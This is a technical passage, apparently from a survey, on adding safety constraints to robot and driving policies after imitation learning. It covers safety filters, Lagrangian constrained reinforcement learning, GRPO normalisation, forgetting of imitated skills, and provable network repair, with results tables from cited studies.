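A policy trained with a filter can perform poorly once the filter is removed. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched off the filter in simulation, the return of their best filter-trained policy fell from 214.1 to 31.2. A policy trained with a ten times heavier penalty on corrections kept an average return of 210.7, but it still violated the constraints.

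*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a cause called action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits a gripper near a glass to 0.1 metres per second. Whether the policy outputs a speed of 0.2 or 2, the gripper moves at 0.1 and the reward is the same. The reward therefore doesn't steer the policy toward the less dangerous output, and the policy may never learn where the limit is. A penalty on the size of each correction favors the lower speed, which explains why the heavier penalty helped the drone.

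*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports an ablation with three moving agents and four obstacles in which 98.3% of episodes had collisions once the safety filter was removed. Training the policy directly on the filter's corrected actions eliminated collisions in that setting. When the same policies controlled 16 agents, though they had not been trained with that many, between 2% and 13% of episodes included a collision.

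Designers may want to drop the filter because it takes time to compute at every step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drift around bends and found that the filter's corrections shrank as the car learned. They suggest that designers could leave the filter out after enough training when computing time is short. The smaller corrections are encouraging, but a designer would have to count violations with the filter off before relying on this, because the drone kept its return without the filter and still broke the constraints.

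### Racing without a filter

Racing is a hard test of whether a policy can learn a constraint, because the fastest line runs close to the edge of the track. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) added a safety term to the imitation loss in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*. A learned model estimates the probability that the car can still finish without a violation after its next action, and the loss penalizes the policy when that probability is low. Using only a camera image and the car's velocity as input, the policy completed 50 consecutive laps, while a policy trained by plain imitation never completed more than ten.

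The policy's laps averaged 5.665 seconds, compared with 4.805 for the expert. The constraint may not have caused the slowdown, because the expert had access to the car's exact state, while the policy worked from images. When the policy also had the exact state, its lap times were similar to those of plain imitation.

A penalty of this kind has a built-in weakness, which Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, analyse for a penalty on the squared distance from the safe set. Suppose the expert takes a bend at 10 metres per second and the safe limit is 8. Training with a penalty of weight λ looks for the speed u that minimises

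$$\tfrac12(u-10)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u-8)^2$$

The answer is u = 8 + 2/(1 + λ), which is above the limit of 8 for every finite λ. This is because the penalty's gradient is zero at the limit, while the imitation term still pulls u toward 10. With λ = 10, u is 8.18. Larger weights reduce the excess but require smaller learning steps, which slow training.

Cao and Borrelli therefore keep imitation and safety apart, and alternate between them:

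1. The network takes one training step toward the expert's actions.
2. A filter looks at what the network would now do in a sample of situations and finds the closest action that it can certify as safe.
3. The network takes a training step toward those safe actions.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, from once per round early in training to eight times later on, with fresh safe actions each time.

In the example, one imitation step might raise the speed from 8 to 8.2. If each safety step then halves the excess, seven steps bring the speed below 8.002. The weight now only has to be large enough for the corrections to finish, and it no longer sets a compromise between the two aims.

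The experiment used a simulated L-shaped track. The expert itself broke the constraints in about a quarter of its episodes. Training used DAgger, so the learner drove part of the time and the expert supplied the action to imitate wherever the learner went. Only the row marked "filter on" uses a filter at run time.

| | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
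| Expert, filter on | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty in the loss, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating method | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The alternating method cut violations from 15.3% to 1.0% with no loss of speed, but with weights of 1 or less it still broke the constraint in 12.7% of episodes. Copying the filtered expert did not achieve the same reduction. Every action it copied was safe, but small copying errors near the edge of the track still took the car over the edge. Even a 1% violation rate breaks a hard constraint, and Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback. They did not report how plain imitation performs with a filter at run time, which would have directly tested adding the constraint at the end.

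The study's theorem assumes that each safety step mainly changes the actions that need correcting. In the race, only 6 to 7.5% of the sampled situations needed correction, yet 88 to 95% of the change in the network's outputs fell on situations that needed none. The theorem's conditions did not hold, so it can't explain the improvement.

Cao and Borrelli traced the gain to the training data instead. They trained new networks by plain imitation, with no safety steps, on the data that DAgger had collected during runs of the alternating method. These networks broke the constraint in 3.6% of episodes, close to the 2.5% for the policies that had collected the data. Networks trained on the data from plain imitation runs broke it in 30.6%. That is twice the rate of the original plain policies, so retraining is noisy, but the two groups of retrained networks differ by much more than that. The safety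 steps had changed where the learner drove early in training, and therefore which situations the expert demonstrated.

### Preparing for a filter that comes later

If the benefit comes from the data, a designer may be able to get it without imposing the constraint during training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* by changing the demonstrations used to train two vision-language-action models, which they ran on a real robot arm. Obstacles blocked the arm's usual path, and the barrier filter ran only at deployment, as in the late-imposition case.

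People usually show a robot the same direct movement many times. Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations the same but varied the route, with some curved paths and some that passed to the left or right, all without obstacles. In a second version, people demonstrated ways around an actual obstacle. This approach is more direct but requires knowing the hazard in advance. Policies trained on the usual demonstrations succeeded safely 0% of the time, while those trained on varied ones reached 90% in the best of the settings tested.

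Their reasoning uses the same distance as Geiger and Straehle's theorem. Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in the usual demonstrations, p_new that in the varied ones, and p_F the distribution that the robot meets when the filter is running. If a fraction β of the data is varied, the training distribution is (1 − β)p₀ + βp_new, and its distance D from p_F satisfies

$$D\big((1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_{\text{new}},\,p_F\big)\ \le\ (1-\beta)\,D(p_0,p_F)+\beta\,D(p_{\text{new}},p_F)$$

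If the varied demonstrations are closer to p_F than the usual ones, mixing in any amount of them brings the training data closer to p_F. Nobody knows p_F before the robot runs, and it changes with the policy, so the designer has to guess which variations will help. For collision avoidance the guess is fairly easy, because the filter pushes the arm to one side of the obstacle or over the top.

*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) relies less on guesswork to produce the variation. While the expert demonstrates, a program pushes the movement toward dangerous situations, so the recordings include the expert's recoveries. The resulting policies are safer on their own and can also run with a filter. In Geiger and Straehle's example, this would be like pushing the demonstrator onto the side strip a few times and recording how to get back.

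## Constrained reinforcement learning after imitation

Varied demonstrations can prepare a policy for a filter, but the policy still learns only from those demonstrations. In constrained reinforcement learning, the base policy trains on the task by trial and error, usually in a simulator, while a program scores each attempt for task reward and safety cost. The policy may then learn a safe technique that nobody demonstrated. Extra training can improve the policy even without the safety cost, so a fair test needs the control described earlier, which gets equal training on the task reward alone.

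### Raising the price of a violation

Most of these methods use a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as a price on safety cost. For a policy π with average reward J_r(π), average cost J_c(π) and cost limit d, training alternates between two updates:

$$\text{change } \pi \text{ to increase } J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

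The step size α controls how fast λ changes. While the cost exceeds its limit, λ rises and violations count for more. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the reward has more influence again.

Suppose the limit is 10, the measured cost is 25, λ is 0.20 and α is 0.01. The new λ is 0.20 + 0.01 × (25 − 10) = 0.35. This change can alter which behaviour training favours. Suppose a fast, rough attempt earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 30, and a careful one earns 92 at a cost of 5. When λ is 0.20, the rough attempt scores 100 − 0.20 × 30 = 94 and the careful one scores 92 − 0.20 × 5 = 91, so training favours the rough one. When λ is 0.35, they score 89.5 and 90.25, so training favours the careful one.

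The designer has to choose a limit but no longer has to guess how much reward a violation is worth. If training has found the best policy within the limit, the final λ is roughly how much reward would be lost if the limit were one unit lower. A final λ of 0.35 would mean that lowering the limit from 10 to 9 would reduce reward by about 0.35 points, however good the training method.

This is still a soft constraint because the limit applies to an average. Pretraining can also give the method a poor starting point. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) pretrained a policy on recordings that included rewards and costs, then continued with constrained reinforcement learning. In a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, the pretrained policy kept its costs far below the limit, gained little reward, and ended up worse than a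 policy that started from random parameters.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons. Pretraining had assigned high costs to any action missing from the recordings, which discouraged the policy from trying anything new. It also did not provide a value of λ suited to the policy it produced. A policy learned by behaviour cloning has no cost estimates to carry over, so only the second problem applies to it directly. Chen and colleagues re-estimate the costs before practice begins, then adjust λ with a controller that reacts faster than the simple update.

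### The pull towards the base policy

Many methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the base policy. They maximise

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where D is the KL divergence from the base policy π₀ and β sets the strength of the pull. The penalty is useful because a reward usually describes only part of a skill. If the can-fetching arm earns a point for each delivery, the reward doesn't specify how to approach a can or how tightly to hold it. The base policy learned these things from its demonstrators, and the penalty discourages training from changing them without a good reason.

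However, the penalty depends only on how much the probabilities of actions change, so it protects a habit of shoving glasses aside as much as it protects a good grip. For a single choice among actions, the policy that maximises the expression above is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\lambda c(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the base policy shoves the glass 90% of the time and reaches around it 10% of the time, and reaching around scores one point more after subtracting the safety cost. The trained policy still shoves the glass 77% of the time with β = 1, and 6% of the time with β = 0.2. No positive β eliminates shoving, and an action the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero.

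Tang and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied β for their driving planner. When the pull toward its pretrained behaviour was weak, the planner moved too far from that behaviour and became less stable. When the pull was strong, the planner's safety didn't improve. A β of 0.1 worked best.

If the base policy breaks the constraint, a designer can loosen the pull during training. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, do this in a loop of three steps:

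1. The policy takes a small step towards higher reward.
2. If the result is too far from the baseline policy, the algorithm moves it to the nearest policy within an allowed distance.
3. If that policy exceeds the cost limit, the algorithm moves it to the nearest policy that it estimates to be within the limit.

The allowed distance from the baseline policy starts small. It grows whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous round, by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the cost and its limit. In one task, a racing game, the car may brake at most five times. A policy that brakes nine times therefore increases the allowed distance by 16 times as much as one that brakes six times. Each round applies the constraint last, so it takes priority over staying close to the baseline policy.

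Across five simulated tasks, the algorithm averaged 40% more reward than the other methods tested, with a tenth as many constraint violations. In the racing game, the baseline policy came from recordings of a person and was very poor, with a reward of about 5. Methods with a fixed pull toward the baseline kept moving closer to it and failed to improve, while methods whose pull faded on a schedule improved slowly. In another task, adjusting the allowed distance from the baseline earned 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed. In a traffic-light control task, the algorithm earned less reward than the other methods, but none of those methods met the constraint.

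These experiments show that a baseline policy can be useful even if it breaks the constraint. In the traffic-light task, staying close to such a policy helped the learner meet the constraint sooner. The experiments don't show how much of an existing skill survives, because the learner did not start as a copy of the baseline policy and only used it as a guide.

### SafeVLA and its control

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a robot policy that had already learned by imitation and trained it further in simulated homes to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn (fetching). Each violation added 1 to the safety cost, such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that had just gone out of view, knocking over something fragile near the target, or touching dangerous equipment like a hot stove. Each cell gives the success rate and the average safety cost per episode.

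| | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, imitation only | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe, trained on task reward only | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed safety penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA, with a Lagrange multiplier | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

The paper's main result is that SafeVLA had an 83.58% lower safety cost and a 3.85% higher task success rate than FLaRe. FLaRe is an existing method that also trains an imitation policy further with reinforcement learning, but without a constraint. The 3.85% is a relative increase, from an average success rate of 78% to 81%.

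FLaRe is the right kind of control. SafeVLA succeeded at fetching more than four times as often as the base policy, but FLaRe achieved nearly all of that gain without a constraint. It is less clear whether the two had equal training, because Zhang and colleagues report training lengths of 15 million steps for the two simpler tasks and 25 million for fetching, but give no separate figures for FLaRe.

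The three-point gain could be due to chance. The reported correlations between cost and success imply a test of about 190 episodes. If each task had that many, even the 4.3-point difference in finding objects would be only slightly more than one standard error. The results therefore show no detectable loss of success from the constraint, but they do not establish that it improved success.

A fixed penalty lowered FLaRe's success rate by 7 points in finding and 15.5 points in fetching. All of this loss was avoidable at that level of safety, because SafeVLA had both higher success and lower safety cost in the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other penalty weights, and no fixed weight that met the cost limit matched the adjustable multiplier's success rate.

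Training on the task reward alone made some behaviour less safe than it had been after imitation. In fetching, the average cost rose from 14.0 to 43.4. The base policy rarely completed the task, so it may have had fewer chances to break things while handling objects. But the difference also appeared in tasks designed to be impossible, where the average cost was 71.7 for FLaRe, 14.6 for the base policy and 2.2 for SafeVLA.

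The training scenes also mattered, because a policy can't learn through practice to respect a constraint it rarely has the opportunity to break. When Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA in single rooms without the special hazards, its success at finding objects fell from 86.5% to 64.5% and its safety cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0.

Even the full version averaged almost two violations per episode when finding objects, so it did not satisfy a hard constraint. The paper also reports success and violations separately, without showing how often episodes were both successful and safe.

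### A fairer comparison in SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) reports safe success. All the methods started from the same vision-language-action model, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations, and all the trained policies received the same number of updates.

SafeDojo's own method replaces the simulator with a learned video model, which predicts what the robot's camera would see after each proposed movement. The policy can therefore practise without physical collisions. One network estimates task progress from the predicted images. Another uses the video model's internal state and the proposed movements to estimate the chance of touching an obstacle. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance task progress against collision risk. The table gives success and safe success rates on real robots and in SafeLIBERO, the simulated scenes with added obstacles that Hu and colleagues created.

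| | Obstacle positions used in training | New obstacle positions | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 52.1% / 39.0% | 52.1% / 43.4% | 20% / 10% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% / 28.5% | 33.1% / 30.5% | 18% / 16% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% / 39.9% | 52.1% / 43.3% | 36% / 14% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% / 45.0% | 56.5% / 49.5% | 40% / 36% |
| WoVR, video model, task reward only | 50.6% / 37.6% | 50.1% / 44.0% | 66% / 22% |
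| WMPO, video model, task reward only | 60.6% / 44.9% | 55.8% / 46.1% | 52% / 18% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% / 53.3% | 57.0% / 49.6% | 76% / 70% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its row is the control that the SafeVLA paper left uncertain. With the same starting point and number of updates, SafeVLA matched PPO's success rate on the familiar obstacle positions and had a safe success rate 5 points higher. So the constraint didn't reduce average success here either.

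Success fell on long tasks, in which the robot has to place two objects in turn, though the average doesn't show it. On the familiar obstacle positions, SafeVLA succeeded in 38% of these episodes, compared with 45% for the base policy and 49% for PPO. Despite this lower success rate, its safe success rate was no better than PPO's (31.0% against 31.5%).

The tests on real robots show most clearly how training on the task reward alone can teach unsafe techniques. WoVR raised success from 20% to 66%, but only 22% of its episodes were safe successes. SafeDojo succeeded safely in 70% of its episodes, so the unsafe techniques weren't necessary for a high success rate. Each method had only 50 trials, ten per task, but the difference in safe success is too large to be explained by chance.

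SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA is harder to interpret because SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, whereas SafeVLA seems to have used one policy for each group of four tasks. WMPO is the better comparison because it also trained a policy per task. On the familiar obstacle positions, SafeDojo's success rate was 4 points higher than WMPO's, and its safe success rate was 8 points higher.

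The multiplier λ also had little time to adapt. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and with a cost limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each update could lower λ by at most 0.01. The starting value therefore mattered a great deal. In one task, success was 46% when λ started at 0.1, 74% at 0.2 and 36% at 0.6. In training this short, λ works much like a fixed penalty that someone has to guess. The researchers started λ at 0.2 in the main experiments, which included the task they had used to choose that value, so the result for that task is probably somewhat optimistic.

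After training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but the robot still touched an obstacle in 28% of its test episodes on the same task. The limit applied to the network's predictions, averaged over the riskiest moments of imagined episodes, and not directly to real contacts.

Practising in a video model did reduce the number of collisions needed for training. SafeDojo learned from 750 recorded episodes with collisions for each group of tasks. For one of those groups, SafeVLA went through 4,282 unsafe episodes while it practised. That many unsafe episodes hardly matter in a simulator, but on real hardware they could rule a method out.

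### Plan-R1 and the collisions that normalisation hid

SafeDojo and many language-model projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy produces a group of attempts from the same starting point, and a program scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes attempts that scored above the mean more likely and those below it less likely.

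Tang and colleagues applied GRPO to their planner after it had learned to imitate nuPlan's human drivers, some of whom were speeding. For each scene, the planner generated four possible trajectories, while a frozen copy of the pretrained model predicted how the other road users would respond. At each step, the reward was zero if the car hit something or left the road. Otherwise, the reward combined comfort, progress, speed compliance and the time left before a possible collision. All scores are out of 100.

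| | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Speed limits | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.83 | 94.64 | 96.57 | 91.64 |
| With ordinary GRPO | 93.87 | 96.93 | 99.65 | 94.11 |
| With corrected GRPO | 97.32 | 97.32 | 99.45 | 91.94 |

Ordinary GRPO improved speed compliance and progress but lowered the collision score, even though collisions received the lowest reward. Tang and colleagues traced the lower score to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

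Suppose two trajectories in one scene score 0.90 and 0.92 because one is slightly more comfortable. Subtracting their mean of 0.91 and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.01 turns the scores into −1 and +1. In another scene, one trajectory collides and scores 0, while the other scores 0.9. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.45, so these scores also become −1 and +1. Training therefore penalizes the collision no more than the slightly less comfortable ride. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation after imitation, so small differences in comfort and progress outweighed the rare collisions.

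The corrected version still subtracts the mean but divides every group by the same constant. After the subtraction, the scores are ±0.01 in the first scene and ±0.45 in the second, so the collision has 45 times as much influence. The corrected version raised the collision score to 97.32, while progress stayed close to its level after imitation.

The drop of 0.96 under ordinary GRPO is small. The scores are consistent with a test of 261 scenes (a comfort score of 99.62, for example, is 260 out of 261), so the drop amounts to two or three scenes, and the corrected version's gain over ordinary GRPO to nine. The case for Tang and colleagues' explanation rests more on the arithmetic and their measurements during training, which showed that groups with and without violations received similar weight.

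In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that the same division can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose two attempts earn the same reward, but one breaks the constraint and has a cost of 1. After subtracting λ times the cost, their scores differ by λ. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 10, so raising λ has no effect within this group. They instead normalise the reward and the cost separately, then multiply the normalised cost by λ. SafeDojo does the same.

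The test used a driving benchmark and a model that had first learned from human driving. The first two columns show the percentage of scenes in which the car obeyed the rule. The last column shows the car's average distance from the human driver's path over four seconds.

| | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6 | 2.54 |
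| GRPO, fixed equal weights | 89.1% | 62.5% | 96.8 | 9.05 |
| Multiplier, combined before normalising | 95.5% | 88.7% | 86.8 | 3.34 |
| Multiplier, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6 | 3.36 |

With fixed weights, the reward included the safety rules, but the model could make up for breaking them by making more progress. The model drove further and left the road more often than it had after imitation. It also moved much further from the human paths than either constrained version did. The constraints therefore seem to have preserved some of the imitated behaviour, presumably because the human drivers mostly stayed on the road.

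Separate normalisation gave the best road-keeping of these four methods, but progress was 4 points lower than after imitation. Some of that loss may be avoidable, because the rule-based planner that sets the benchmark's standard for full progress stayed on the road in 98.8% of scenes. However, the planner had exact information about its surroundings, which the trained model lacked. The model also missed its target of obeying each rule in 99% of scenes, so a designer who needed a hard constraint would still have to add a filter.

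With ordinary GRPO, making the reward zero after any violation raised road-keeping only from 78.9% to 80.0% and lowered collision avoidance from 95.3% to 89.7%. Girgis and colleagues explain that a zero reward provides little information about how to improve an attempt that is still unsafe.

### Forgetting the imitated skill

Further training can also damage parts of the skill unrelated to the constraint. If the can-fetching arm has to learn a new way to reach between the glasses, it will seldom grasp a can while it practises, so it will have little chance to practise dropping cans into the bin. The same neural network controls both movements, and each update that improves the reaching may alter the dropping. By the time the arm can reach a can safely, it may no longer be able to drop it into the bin.

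*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a simulated robot. The task had four stages: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall. The robot had already learned the last two stages and had to learn the first two through reinforcement learning without a safety constraint. After 100,000 steps, its success at the last stage had fallen to zero. When training reached that stage again, the robot relearned it slowly and in a different way. On the whole task, it did about as well as a robot that had started with no skills.

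Rehearsal prevented most of this loss. The researchers stored situations from the last two stages and penalised the policy for departing from its original actions in those situations. The policy then completed all four stages 80% of the time.

The effect of a KL penalty depends on the situations in which it measures the policy's change. A common version measures it in the situations the policy currently reaches. This version failed on the four-stage task because it pulled the robot back towards its original behaviour in the first two stages, which the robot had never learned to do. It worked best in NetHack, a dungeon game, where the base policy had learned by imitating an expert program and was already fairly competent. That policy scored about 5,000 points. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the score, while training with the penalty raised it to over 10,000.

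Even in NetHack, a policy trained with the common version struggled to keep its ability to solve a puzzle deeper in the dungeon, because it seldom got that far early in training. Rehearsing the expert's stored games preserved that ability better. For a robot under a new constraint, this suggests storing demonstrations of the later stages and rehearsing them while the robot learns to do the early stages safely. The demonstrations need to obey the constraint, or rehearsal will preserve the violations too.

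Overall success rate is a poor way to detect forgetting, since a policy may score low simply because it hasn't yet learned the early stages. Wołczyk and colleagues instead measured success at each stage, started some test episodes in the later parts of the task, and checked how much probability the policy still gave to the original actions. After 100,000 steps, the robot never succeeded in the last stage, even though it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions there, so a partial loss was enough to make it fail.

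A model can also forget tasks that the new training doesn't include. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned language models and a simulated robot policy on new tasks, then tested their earlier abilities. The further a model had moved from the original in KL divergence, the more it had forgotten. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the models less than supervised fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting. This favours reinforcement learning under a constraint over fine-tuning on new safe demonstrations, although the experiments didn't impose constraints.

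Large robot models may be less prone to forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters, but *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such models forget much less than small policies trained from scratch when they learn one task after another. Even when their performance on an old task falls, they may still retain the relevant knowledge.

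Size and pretraining don't remove the risk, however. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Video PreTraining, a policy that learned to play Minecraft by imitation. When its developers later trained it with reinforcement learning but without the KL penalty, it improved at first and then collapsed. The paper also reports that forgetting is milder with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

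Forgetting might explain why SafeVLA did worse than PPO on the long tasks in the SafeDojo experiments. If the robot took longer to learn to pick up the first object safely, it would have had less practice with the second. Excessive caution could also explain the result, since SafeVLA's episodes on those tasks averaged 525 steps, compared with 461 for PPO. Counting how often each policy placed the first object, and how often it then placed the second, would help to distinguish these explanations.

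## Repairing a trained policy

Reinforcement learning under a constraint can change the whole policy, including skills unrelated to the constraint. Repair instead starts from specified failures and removes them while changing the trained network as little as possible. If the can-fetching arm hits the glass only when it reaches from the left, the engineer wants to correct that reach and leave the grip, the lift and the drop as they were.

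A small change also keeps earlier tests useful. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) says that a patch must be small enough that the rest of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, still holds. But *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing even a single weight can alter the network's output for every input.

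### Three quantities to report

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, judge a repair by how many of the specified failures it fixes (efficacy), how many similar failures it also fixes (generalisation), and how much correct behaviour it loses (drawdown). Let N be the original network and N′ the repaired one, and let Acc be the share of a set of inputs that a network handles correctly. R contains the failures to fix, G contains similar inputs that the repair didn't use, and D contains inputs that represent what the network already does well. Then

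$$\text{efficacy}=\mathrm{Acc}(N',R)$$

$$\text{generalisation}=\mathrm{Acc}(N',G)-\mathrm{Acc}(N,G)$$

$$\text{drawdown}=\mathrm{Acc}(N,D)-\mathrm{Acc}(N',D)$$

A lookup table of corrected answers would have perfect efficacy and no drawdown, but it would fix nothing outside the table. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares repair methods on 500 failures in one image-recognition test. CARE had a drawdown of only 0.1% but fixed none of the failures. TRADE fixed them all, with a drawdown of 46.8%. The paper's own method fixed them all with no measurable drawdown.

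Like the safety tax, drawdown is a loss of competence from imposing constraints after training. It is a net figure, so a repair that breaks 50 correct answers and corrects 50 wrong ones has zero drawdown, unless D contains only inputs the original network handled correctly.

### Learning from a backup controller

A safety filter's record of interventions is a ready-made list of failures. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, paired a policy with a backup controller that looks several steps ahead and takes over if the policy's next action would leave no safe way to continue. Their simpler repair method has three steps:

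1. Run the policy with the backup controller, and record each situation and the action the system took.
2. Fine-tune the policy on all the recordings so far.
3. Repeat until the backup controller no longer intervenes.

This resembles DAgger with the backup controller as the demonstrator, but the backup controller is designed only for safety, so a policy that copies it perfectly also copies its poor task performance. The loss in task performance depends on how often the backup controller intervenes. Suppose each of the H steps in an episode has a task cost between 0 and 1, and the backup controller intervenes in a share ε of episodes. The other episodes stay the same, and an intervention can add at most 1 to the cost of each later step, so the average extra cost is at most εH. Zhou and colleagues give a looser bound, with a term that grows with the square of H.

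Their second method keeps the policy closer to the original, π₀. Starting from the safe policy that the first method produced, it looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{t}\tfrac12\,\|\pi_\theta(x_t)-\pi_0(x_t)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(x_t)\le 0\ \text{ at every step } t$$

where x_t is the situation at step t and φ is positive when that situation is unsafe. In practice, the program shifts the recorded safe trajectories toward what the original policy would have done, without letting them become unsafe, and trains the policy on the result. The policy therefore imitates its original self wherever the constraint allows. The method needs neither the original training data nor a reward.

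Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated car that had learned by imitation to drive at 8 metres per second in the middle of its lane. Each control step lasted 0.03 seconds. They added a patch of ice to a roundabout and required the car to return to its lane within five seconds if it left. The original policy failed to do this.

| | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
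|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original policy, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| With backup controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Simple repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Repair close to the original, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Running the backup controller without any repair added 34 steps. All of that loss was avoidable, because the policy from the second method obeyed the rule and finished in 413 steps, seven fewer than the original policy on the same ice. The backup controller also took an average of 0.39 seconds to compute an answer, 13 times the length of a control step, so it was too slow for a real car in this form.

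When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the policy from the simple repair still steered inward where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The policy from the second method stayed in its lane. Both tests used the same roundabout, so they don't show whether either repair would help on ice elsewhere.

The second method also did better in a simulation where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The base policy, trained by reinforcement learning, took 83.8 steps on average. Under a new speed limit at the top, the simple repair took 89.3 steps and the second method took 84.9, so at least 4.4 of the 5.5 steps the simple repair added were avoidable.

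A collision predictor can take the place of the backup controller. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, cloned a policy from 60 joystick-driven runs through a simulated hospital. They trained the predictor on three hours of random wandering, then adjusted the policy to avoid predicted collisions while staying close to its original actions. The repaired policy reached the goal in 98.1% of runs, up from 68.7%, and kept a safe distance from obstacles 97.8% of the time, up from 74.4%. Two constrained reinforcement learning methods that started from the same cloned policy reached the goal in 72 to 78% of runs after three hours of practice. After 18 to 30 hours, they reached it in 90 to 97% of runs and were slightly safer than the repaired policy.

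The repair depended on an accurate predictor. When the predictor was less than 96% accurate, the robot reached the goal in fewer than 90% of runs, although it was still safe more than 94% of the time. Mistakes about what counts as a failure therefore reduced task competence more than safety.

### Repairs with guarantees

Fine-tuning on failures doesn't guarantee that they will disappear. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead treat the failures as equations to solve. This is difficult because many networks use units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Changing a weight changes the values that pass through the network and can also switch later units on or off, so its effect on the output is hard to calculate.

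One repair method keeps two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the second computes the output. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the output varies in proportion to the change. Finding the smallest change that fixes every listed failure is then a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

A small example from the paper has one input and one output. The network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5, where the answer should lie between −1 and −0.8. It returns −1 for the input 1.5, where the answer should lie between −0.2 and 0. If three weights change by a, b and c, the new outputs are

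$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5a,\qquad N'(1.5)=-1-1.5a+1.5b+c$$

Setting a to 0.6 fixes the first answer but lowers the second to −1.9. Raising b by about 1.13 then brings the second up to −0.2. These are the smallest changes in total size that satisfy both requirements. As in this example, correcting one answer can damage another that shares the same weights.

In their largest test, Sotoudeh and Thakur applied their guaranteed repair to an image classifier, using up to 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify. The repaired classifier got all of them right, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the classifier until it got them all right lowered that accuracy by 8.2 to 15.4 points. A gentler form of fine-tuning did not lower it, but the classifier then got at most 28% of the difficult photographs right. The figures for the guaranteed repair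 are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer gave the smallest drop in accuracy.

A second network issues turning advice to help an aircraft avoid another aircraft. The repair kept all 5,466 previously correct answers correct, while fine-tuning made 650 of them wrong. The repair also corrected about 95% of 5,466 similar failures. Its guarantee covered only ten two-dimensional slices of the network's five-dimensional input space.

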